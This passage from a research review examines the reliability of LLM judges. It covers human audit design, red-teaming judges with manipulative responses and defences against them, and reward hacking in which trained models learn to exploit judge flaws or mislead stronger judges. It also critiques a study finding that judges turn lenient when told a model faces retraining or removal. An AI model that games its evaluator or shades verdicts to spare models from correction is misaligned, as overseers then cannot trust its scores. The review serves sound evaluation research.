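Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed missed the 20.1% of false claims that all three had accepted. JuryProbe removed these false acceptances with almost the same number of calls, but it never rechecks rejections, so the panel still rejected 42% of true claims. The judges were close to guessing on this task, and checking was unusually easy because the sources directly contradicted the false claims. When a weak search tool supplied the sources for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

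The method assesses a panel's reliability on a type of claim, but can't pick out individual unreliable verdicts. Once it flags a panel, it checks every claim the panel accepts, so it saves work only on panels it doesn't flag. On an artificial set of self-contradictory claims, it never flagged the panel, which avoided source checks on about 28% of claims but let through 1.3% of false claims instead of 0.9%. Zhou and Lin have not shown that it can reliably identify a trustworthy panel on natural claims. An earlier clean result can also become outdated. When claims with altered numbers replaced the self-contradictory ones, the panel accepted 42.9% of false claims, and only a fresh labelled sample revealed the change.

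Shared beliefs can be harder to detect than shared factual errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked judges to predict from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors and compares sales or sign-ups. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) but only weakly with the actual outcomes (about 0.2).

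Dooskin let the panel abstain unless at least 80% of its votes agreed. The panel then made predictions for 49% of tests, and its kappa with the outcomes rose from 0.14 to 0.29. A stricter rule, which required a unanimous panel, failed on 109 held-out tests. The panel made 33 predictions, and all 31 that could be compared with an earlier run matched it, yet the panel's kappa with the outcomes was −0.10. This sample is too small to refute the gain from abstention, but the 80% rule was one of four settings tried on the same data. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, and reports these unfavourable results in full.

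### Auditing the accepted verdicts

Checking escalated verdicts reveals little about errors among the accepted ones, so people also need to check a random sample of accepted verdicts. For example, if a pipeline accepts 8,000 of 10,000 verdicts, people could check all 2,000 escalated verdicts and a random 200 of the accepted ones.

| | Items | Checked | Judge wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
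| **Escalated** | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| **Accepted** | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |

Dividing the 610 errors found by the 2,200 items checked gives an error rate of 27.7%, which is far too high because the sample consists mostly of difficult items. Each accepted item had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, so it should count 40 times. In general,

estimated error rate = (1 / total items) × sum over checked items of (error / chance of selection)

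where the error is 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 otherwise. Here the estimate is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. If people correct all 600 errors in the escalated group, about 400 errors remain, or 4% of all items. With only 200 audited verdicts, the plausible range is roughly 2% to 7%.

A pipeline can also check a larger share of risky items. If it checks 10% of medical answers and 1% of the rest, each error found counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. Large weights make the estimate less stable, because one more error found in the second group adds 100 to the estimated total. No weight can correct for items that had no chance of being selected, so the pipeline must check some items from every group. Prediction-powered inference can use the same weights to correct an average score.

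### When the checker is wrong

People also make mistakes when they check. In the Google DeepMind study, which took its reference labels from specialists trained in fact-checking, single raters were right on 75.1% of sentences and the majority of several raters on 80.6%. The judge was right on 87.7%, so sending every sentence to these raters would have made the results worse. Single raters improved with practice, reaching 82.7% in a later round.

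Even careful checkers can make mistakes that, like wrong reference labels, make a judge look worse than it is, so an audit shouldn't count every disagreement as the judge's error.

Escalated items are often difficult for people too. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each pair, and on average 90.2% of people chose the majority label when the judges had been confident, compared with 81.5% when the judges had abstained. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studied whether chatbots agree with users inappropriately, similarly found that the judge's disagreements with people were concentrated on items that people also found ambiguous. Its annotators discussed their conflicting labels before settling on final ones, so the agreement between their final labels overstates how well they agreed independently.

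Some disagreements between annotators matter more than others, depending on how the pipeline uses the labels. Two annotators in *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave different grades to 18 of 60 replies, but only two of those pairs of grades fell on opposite sides of the cut-off used in the main analysis.

Some items have no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between raters: different interpretations, lapses of attention, and being forced to choose one answer. Suppose 30% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 40% find both answers reasonable. If a quarter of that last group picks "toxic" when forced to choose, 40% of all labels will be "toxic". If three quarters do, 60% will be, so the majority label changes even though nobody's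 view of the comment has changed.

When a question has several reasonable answers, a judge that picks a different one from the human raters will seem inaccurate, even if it would rate the same answers as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option to yes-or-no questions.

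People's standards can also change while they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) called this "criteria drift" in a study of nine practitioners who graded a model that extracted names from tweets. Five added criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had wanted every extracted item to be a proper noun but later decided that most was enough. One participant twice marked down an output only to be consistent with earlier grades. The study was small, but it shows why early and late labels may follow different rules.

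The most serious problem with human checks is that people may share the judge's mistake. In the A/B-test study, fifteen practitioners with experience of such tests agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but did no better than chance at predicting the outcomes (a kappa of −0.03). Human checkers would probably have confirmed many of the judges' wrong predictions, so real outcomes are a better check where they are available.

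### What happens when people see the verdict first

A human label is less independent when the person reviews a judge's verdict instead of judging from scratch, though reviewing seems easier. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations with or without a model's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its labels.

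| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's score against the human labels (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the higher score is due entirely to the change in the human labels. The suggestions saved no time, although annotators may have spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators also felt more confident with the suggestions. Unassisted annotators applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

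This task was subjective, and some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. The Google DeepMind study had reference answers, so it could measure whether the judge's help made raters more or less accurate. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, showing raters the judge's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the judge was right. When the judge was wrong, seeing this information made raters significantly less accurate than raters without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce the harm from the judge's mistakes.

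Showing raters only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the judge was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared in the later round with more practised raters, whose accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw everything, including the judge's confidence.

Experts who form their own view first may resist bad advice better. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on their own, then saw a judge's scores and could revise theirs. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the judge's scores with errors. In 77% of comparisons between a planted error and a correct score, the experts agreed less with the error (counting ties as half). But subtler mistakes would be harder to catch, since each planted score differed from the judge's original by at least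 two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only errors that experts could verify from the video.

The experts' average error on unaltered scores also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, after they saw the judge's comments. This drop is weaker evidence that the comments helped, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the comments.

### A protocol for human checks

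Hiding the verdict prevents this kind of deference, but *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) objects that it leaves experts without support on long, demanding responses. The paper proposes that experts decide which facts an answer should contain and that a model only looks for those facts. This gives people a narrower task, but someone still has to check the model's matches. For those checks, and for ordinary verdicts, the evidence supports the following procedure:

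1. Select all escalated items and a random sample of accepted ones, and record each item's chance of selection.
2. Have the checkers read a few dozen outputs and settle the rubric before they start. If they change it later, they should relabel the earlier items.
3. Remove the judge's verdict and confidence and the candidate's name. Shuffle escalated and accepted items together, because knowing that an item was escalated reveals that the judge was unsure.
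4. Have two people label a random share of the items independently, with an option for items that have more than one reasonable answer. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.
5. Store the labels before comparing them with the judge's verdicts.
6. Ask a third person to settle disputes without knowing which label came from the judge.

Published studies often follow only part of this. *Beyond Belief* removed the experimental condition labels, shuffled the replies and used two annotators for one set. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sampled 105 responses across models and prompt conditions and sealed the human ratings before comparing them with the judge's. But it used a single rater, so it can't show how often a second rater would have disagreed.

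The last step can introduce its own bias. If the third person reviews only pass-or-fail items on which the first person and the judge disagree, every label they change will then match the judge's verdict, so the judge's measured accuracy can only rise. The third person should therefore also review a random sample of items on which the first person and the judge agreed, to find mistakes that both made.

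## How is a judge red-teamed, and what have the tests found?

Random spot-checks rarely include garbled, oddly formatted or manipulative responses. Red-teaming a judge means producing such inputs on purpose. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect responses whose correct verdict is known.
2. Make changes that should leave the verdict alone, such as new line spacing, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content.
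3. Make changes that should reverse the verdict, such as adding a violation to a safe response.
4. Run the judge on the altered responses and on exact copies of the originals.
5. Count the wrong verdicts separately for each type of change.

A test needs edits that should reverse the verdict as well as layout changes that should not affect it, because a judge that approves everything would pass a test of layout changes alone. Exact copies show how much the judge's verdicts vary when the input stays the same. If reformatting changes 9 of 100 verdicts, but 6 also change on exact copies, the new format probably accounts for only about 3.

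Counting acceptances separately for each kind of response matters because an average can hide a serious fault. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges of mathematics answers with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted the others, so its average over all 14 was about 6%.

### Errors in the test items

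A language model usually writes the altered responses, and it can make mistakes. A paraphrase may drop a caveat, and an expanded answer may add useful detail and deserve a higher score. If 10 of 100 planted violations turn out to be harmless, a perfect judge scores 90% on the set, while a judge that flags everything scores 100%.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for testing LLM judges from the research organisation RAND. One model writes altered test items, a second can check them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. For tests on transcripts of AI agents, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the writing model's safety training interfered. They edited only 2 of the 16 transcripts that the tool had altered to meet the rubric.

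### RAND's results

The RAND team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The judges gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens public safety, and HarmBench, which covers harmful requests in general. On Persuade, they graded student essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected verdict.

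| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changes (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

The most worrying result for safety testing is the 50% score for reversed labels on FORTRESS, the same as guessing would get on a yes-or-no verdict. The weakest judge scored 30%.

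Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout do more damage than changes to wording. Comparison with exact copies supports this only on HarmBench. On Persuade, the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones, so most of the failures there have another cause. Part of the cause is the scoring, which counts a grade one point off as a failure. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more damage than layout changes.

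Most tests also used only about ten items. A judge that gets five of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. Averaging over four judges narrows this range only a little, because all four saw the same items.

On the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet and missed 5 of the 16 planted violations, while the other judges missed 2 each. Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 compliant transcripts, compared with 1 for each of the others. The best panel of three made as many errors as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

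### Judges in adversarial safety tests

Developers often validate a safety judge on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, then use it to measure whether attacks on a chatbot succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies three ways in which responses to attacks differ from those used for validation. Attacks can distort a model's output, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

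The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They tested four specialised safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of attack and model. Their accuracy was often close to 50%. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" did not help, because harmful responses barely scored higher than harmless ones.

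Adding judges did not help much either. The average of several judges' scores still had no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some types of request the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. When three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was typically right only 17% to 30% of the time, which suggests that their errors were strongly correlated.

"Coin flip" overstates how bad these judges are in general. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the set leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would mark as harmless. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and a second judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy would be 94.6%, but its accuracy in the study would be 55%.

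Evaluations commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. In one comparison, the attack that made the most attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

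They also offer a reduced benchmark of 41 types of request on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. Its scores are more trustworthy but cover less, because it leaves out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise.

### The wording of the question

A judge's errors also depend on how the prompt words the question. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges the same question in a positive and a negative form, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A judge that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself.

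All 14 judges contradicted themselves at least sometimes. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average rate, 5.7% over four tasks, and the smallest Llama model had the highest, 66.3%. Larger models generally did better, but a low average did not guarantee a low rate on every task. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of toxicity questions and on 10.7% of questions about whether a response gave real help with a prohibited goal. Llama models mostly leaned towards "yes" and OpenAI's towards "no", so the same change of wording could raise one judge's count of harmful responses and lower another's.

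This test, like swapping the order of two responses, needs no human labels. Exactly one of two contradictory answers is wrong, so a judge's average error rate over the two wordings must be at least half its contradiction rate. For GPT-5 on prohibited goals, the average error rate is therefore at least 5.3%. It could be much higher, because a judge can be wrong under both wordings. A pipeline can run both wordings and escalate the contradictions. Another test of this kind varies the prompt's description of what the verdict will cause.

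The rest of the prompt matters too, especially when a response tries to manipulate the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test framework called *RobustJudge* and compared several published judge prompts. In one test, judges chose between a good translation and a poor one that contained manipulative text. Llama 3.1 8B failed to pick the good translation 1% of the time with the prompt from Arena-Hard and 43% of the time with one from Google. Mistral 7B did better with Google's prompt, failing 44% of the time, compared with 62% with Arena-Hard's.

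Li and colleagues then searched for a more robust prompt by changing one component at a time. The resulting prompt reduced Mistral's failure rate to 17.5%. But OpenChat 3.5, the judge used in the search, failed 6.1% of the time with the new prompt and only 2.1% with the Arena-Hard prompt, although they describe the new prompt as consistently better than the existing ones. A prompt that protects one judge therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

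A newer or more capable judge did not reliably protect against manipulation. Manipulation raised GPT-5's scores in 82.8% of cases and gpt-oss-120b's in 92.1%, compared with 62.3% for JudgeLM-13B, an older model built for judging. These figures count any rise, however small, after adjusting for changes in the response's quality, so they include cases in which the quality fell and the score stayed the same. The average rise is more informative, and it was smaller for GPT-5 (about 1.2 points out of 10) than for JudgeLM (1.7) or gpt-oss-120b (2.6).

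### What the defences cost

The same study tested eight defences on translations. The middle column shows how often manipulation still worked. For filters, the last column gives the share of normal responses they let through. For the other defences, it measures how well the judge kept its usual scores on normal responses.

| Defence | Manipulation still works | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
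| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Breaking words into smaller pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| The same filter, applied to short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second model that looks for manipulation | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the response | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instructions after the response | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning the judge in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
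| Separate, structured fields for instructions and response | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The three defences that only add text to the prompt did not help. Of the defences, the second model had the best combined score, which gives equal weight to successful manipulation and loss of normal judging performance. It scored 30.3, where lower is better, but using no defence scored slightly better, at 29.9.

The right weights depend on how common manipulation is. If 100 of 10,000 responses are manipulative, the second model reduces the number that succeed from about 60 to 27, but it also blocks about 3,300 normal responses. A pipeline could send the blocked responses to human reviewers, though few pipelines would have enough reviewers to check that many. Filtering makes more sense when candidates have a strong incentive to cheat, as in a public competition.

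### When the candidate trains on the verdicts

A flaw in the judge that normal outputs almost never trigger can still ruin a training run, because training rewards the outputs the judge overrates and so makes them more common.

Errors that the candidate cannot learn to trigger do much less harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in training, most of them on tasks with checkable answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded any response that contained a certain word. The model ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. (Random errors are not always harmless. A different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.)

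A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in training. Lyu and colleagues propose a better predictor, which they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

The training runs had 256 responses per step. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of flawed response 90% of the time, but the candidate writes it in only 0.3% of cases. The flaw's exposure, meaning the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step, is 256 × 0.003 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7. A flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the candidate writes in 4% of cases has an exposure of about 6.1, so the candidate should learn it first.

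Across 36 training runs with seven judges, the candidate learned to exploit a flaw in the judge in 12 runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. A judge fine-tuned to check answers was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems candidates exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

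All 12 cases involved hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted response may be the only one rewarded, so it has a large effect on training.

These experiments show which flaw a candidate exploits first, but not how often exploitation starts naturally. The candidate was a small model that almost never produced the flaws unprompted, so the researchers added examples to its earlier training data. Without those examples, the model showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

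Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed exploitation that arose on its own during training. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and measured what share three stronger judges unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

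Even with the stronger judge, the candidate could exploit gaps in the rubric, and testing whether the judge applies the rubric correctly would not reveal this. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors or padding. After the candidate was trained with the stronger judge, the three reference judges preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

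Training can also spread a judge's mistakes on a few answers to a whole type of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this type that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had kept most of this knowledge.

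The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because most of them shared the doubt. Averaging several reward models has the same weakness. In contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question and the error hardly spread. A red team should therefore count errors by type of question as well as by type of change.

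### When a stronger judge is fooled too

A stronger judge can fail to catch exploitation when it checks a trained model, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned small judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score, to imitate gpt-oss-120b. They then trained candidates with these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

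On a fixed test set, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But when candidates were trained against the judge without reasoning, it came to give them almost full marks while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Candidates trained against the reasoning judge scored highly with both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

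In the second result, one candidate, based on Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to succeed because it had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of doing the task. The researchers found this in all 100 examples they inspected. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's prompt to target this behaviour did not stop it.

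An earlier study, *RLSR* (2025), found that GPT-4o resisted such exploitation while smaller judges did not, and suggested that judges might improve faster than the methods that fool them. The newer result doesn't rule this out, but it shows that a candidate can fool a much larger judge, even one it never trained against. People need to read a sample of the trained model's responses, especially if its scores have risen suddenly.

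### Repairing a judge

Once a test finds a fault, a developer can add examples of it to the judge's training data. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed into short, empty responses that the judge kept accepting. The researchers then made a judge that was robust to this failure and still performed well on standard tests.

Such a repair may only lead the candidate to exploit another flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a fixed rule that blocked one flaw, and the candidate still exploited the judge in all four. When the rule blocked the flaw that the candidate had originally exploited first, it began exploiting another only 10 to 20 steps later than before, in a run of 300 steps. One judge, xVerify, withstood every run. It accepted each of the 14 kinds of flawed response on at most 0.4% of problems, but it only compares answers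 with a reference solution, which is a much narrower task than grading an essay. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most repairs against only one kind of error.

Developers can also plant faults in a judge and practise finding them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that gives a judge known biases, so researchers can check whether a monitoring method detects when a candidate starts to exploit them.

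### What a passed test shows

A judge may have faults that a red team's inputs don't reveal. Even for the type of input tested, a judge that makes no errors on ten items could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A high failure rate on hand-picked inputs also doesn't establish the judge's error rate in normal use.

Tests that a developer has used to improve a judge are especially weak evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels on 80% of a small set drawn from 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

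A judge that passes every standard test can also fail a tailored one. Li and colleagues tried known forms of manipulation on a commercial judging service from Alibaba, and its scores barely changed. A search aimed at that service also did not reliably raise the scores of a flawed response. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the response as well, its scores varied widely and reached about 8 out of 10 at some lengths. They showed this on only one example.

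Test results also become unreliable when the judge or the candidate changes. Qwen3.8-27B did not accept the kind of response that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had accepted on 84.7% of problems, but a new version could also introduce a fault. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A team that trains a candidate against a judge therefore needs to repeat the tests during training, with responses from the current version of the candidate.

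## Does telling a judge the consequences of its verdict change the verdict?

A judge's prompt may mention what will happen to the candidate, for example that the developer will retrain any model with low scores. This consequence framing has no bearing on whether a response is harmful, so it shouldn't affect the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Context Over Content*. They found that three judges became more lenient, and that the one judge whose reasoning they could read never mentioned the framing. Their tables support some leniency, mainly on borderline responses, but the average effect is about half as large as they report.

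### The experiment

The team collected 1,520 responses to questions from HarmBench, MT-Bench and WildGuard, a set of adversarial requests to chatbots. There were equal numbers of four kinds of response:

- safe and helpful answers, written by Qwen2.5-72B
- borderline answers, which Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o-mini wrote to be subtly harmful or misleading
- refusals, written by GPT-4o-mini
- overtly harmful answers, taken from existing datasets

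The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B below), which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short passage headed "important context".

| Framing | What the added text said | Predicted effect |
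|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Models with consistently low scores will undergo retraining | More lenient |
| Decommissioning | Models with consistently low safety scores will be permanently removed | Much more lenient |
| Deployment | Models with consistently high safety scores will reach millions of users | Stricter |

The main measure compares each framing with the neutral prompt on the same responses:

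verdict shift = % marked unsafe with the framing − % marked unsafe with the neutral prompt

A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. The largest shifts that Gupta and colleagues highlight were on HarmBench's borderline responses. The table shows how many of those responses each judge marked unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
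| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

(Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 have identical figures in three columns, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.)

The largest shift was R1-32B's fall of 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%. It occurred under the deployment framing, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to decommissioning in their discussion. They had expected the deployment framing to make judges stricter, presumably because a lenient mistake could expose millions of people to an unsafe model. They call the opposite result the "deployment paradox".

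### The average shift is smaller than reported

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points across HarmBench and WildGuard, but these figures do not match the detailed results in their appendix. The appendix lists eight shifts for each judge and framing (four kinds of response on two benchmarks), and the averages of these range from −0.3 to −2.6 points.

| Judge | Retraining: reported / recomputed | Decommissioning: reported / recomputed | Deployment: reported / recomputed |
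|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 / −1.3 | −3.0 / −1.2 | −2.7 / −0.9 |
| R1-32B | −3.1 / −2.6 | −2.2 / −1.7 | −2.8 / −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 / −2.6 | −2.6 / −1.1 | −3.5 / −2.4 |

All nine averages are still negative, but their mean is −1.6 instead of −2.9. The three reported figures for Qwen2.5-72B equal its averages on HarmBench alone, so the calculation may have left out WildGuard. Omitting WildGuard would make the average shift look larger, because the shift averages −2.7 points on HarmBench and only −0.5 on WildGuard.

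The next table shows the recomputed shifts by kind of response. The MT-Bench column omits R1-32B because the appendix lists only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses in each printed row for that model.

| Response | HarmBench | WildGuard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Borderline | −5.9 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| Overtly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

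The judges became more lenient towards borderline responses on all three benchmarks, which is the best evidence that the effect is real. However, they became stricter towards refusals on MT-Bench under every framing. MT-Bench questions are ordinary, so refusing to answer them is unhelpful but harmless, yet the judges marked more than half of these refusals unsafe even with the neutral prompt. They were apparently using "unsafe" to mean "bad". Of the 30 MT-Bench shifts in the appendix, 14 are towards strictness, 13 towards leniency and 3 are zero.

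### Could the shifts be chance?

The paper's main significance test leaves out MT-Bench. It counts 58 of the 72 shifts on the other two benchmarks as lenient and compares this with coin tossing, which gives a probability below 0.001. But the count includes shifts of zero. In the printed figures, 46 shifts are negative (more lenient), 10 are zero and 16 are positive, so 56 are at or below zero, not 58. Six of the zeros come from Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on refusals. It marked no refusals unsafe with the neutral prompt, so it could not have become more lenient.

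The test also treats the 72 shifts as independent, although each set of three framings shares one neutral run. If that run produced a few extra unsafe verdicts by chance, all three framings would look lenient. Averaging each set of three leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are lenient, 5 strict and 2 unchanged. If we ignore the two unchanged ones, coin tossing would produce at least 17 lenient results out of 22 about 0.8% of the time. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, though this calculation also assumes too much independence, because all three judges read the same responses. Lenient results outnumber strict ones 11 to 0 on HarmBench but only 6 to 5 on WildGuard, so nearly all the evidence comes from HarmBench.

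Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the neutral prompt, so they could not measure how much verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. In Ayyagari's tests, judges changed up to 9.7% of their verdicts on identical input. If 10% of 150 verdicts change at random, the share marked unsafe typically moves by about 2.6 points, which is more than most of the shifts in Gupta's study. R1-32B, which produced the peak result, ran at a temperature of 0.6, so its verdicts probably varied more than those of the other two judges, which ran at zero.

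Only nine of the 72 shifts exceed 5 points, but all nine are towards leniency and eight concern borderline responses, a pattern random variation would be unlikely to produce. The researchers also ran a paired test on each of what they describe as the five largest shifts, and all five were significant. However, their list leaves out some larger shifts towards strictness, such as DeepSeek-V3's +11.3 points on MT-Bench refusals under the decommissioning framing. Testing only shifts chosen for their size also makes the results look more significant than they are.

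The paper says that every judgment produced a verdict, but for R1-32B, each row in the appendix lists only 129 to 140 of the 150 WildGuard responses. If the missing responses differ between prompts, a percentage could move by a few points.

Agreement between the three judges is also weaker support than it seems. The paper presents DeepSeek-V3 as a replication in a different family, but R1-32B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's output, so it is related to both of the other judges.

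### More lenient is not always less accurate

A judge that calls fewer safe responses unsafe is making fewer errors on them, but Gupta and colleagues treat any shift as a corruption of the verdict. With the retraining framing, the share of HarmBench's safe and helpful responses that Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called unsafe fell from 10.0% to 7.3%, while the share of overtly harmful responses it missed rose from 4.0% to 5.3%.

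The averages show the same trade-off. With the framings, judges correctly called HarmBench's safe and helpful responses safe 2.0 points more often, but called its overtly harmful ones unsafe 2.2 points less often. They distinguished the two about as well as before but needed slightly more evidence to call a response unsafe. This can still be a serious problem for a safety test, where missing a harmful response is usually worse than a false alarm.

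The shifts are largest for borderline responses, but nobody knows which verdicts on those responses were right. The researchers instructed a model to write subtly harmful text, but people did not check whether it had. One example in the paper is an accurate answer about household chemicals that leaves out safety advice, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is unsafe. With the neutral prompt, the judges flagged only 33% to 39% of HarmBench's borderline responses. If the true share of unsafe responses were 25%, the framings would have made these rates more accurate.

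### What the judge's reasoning leaves out

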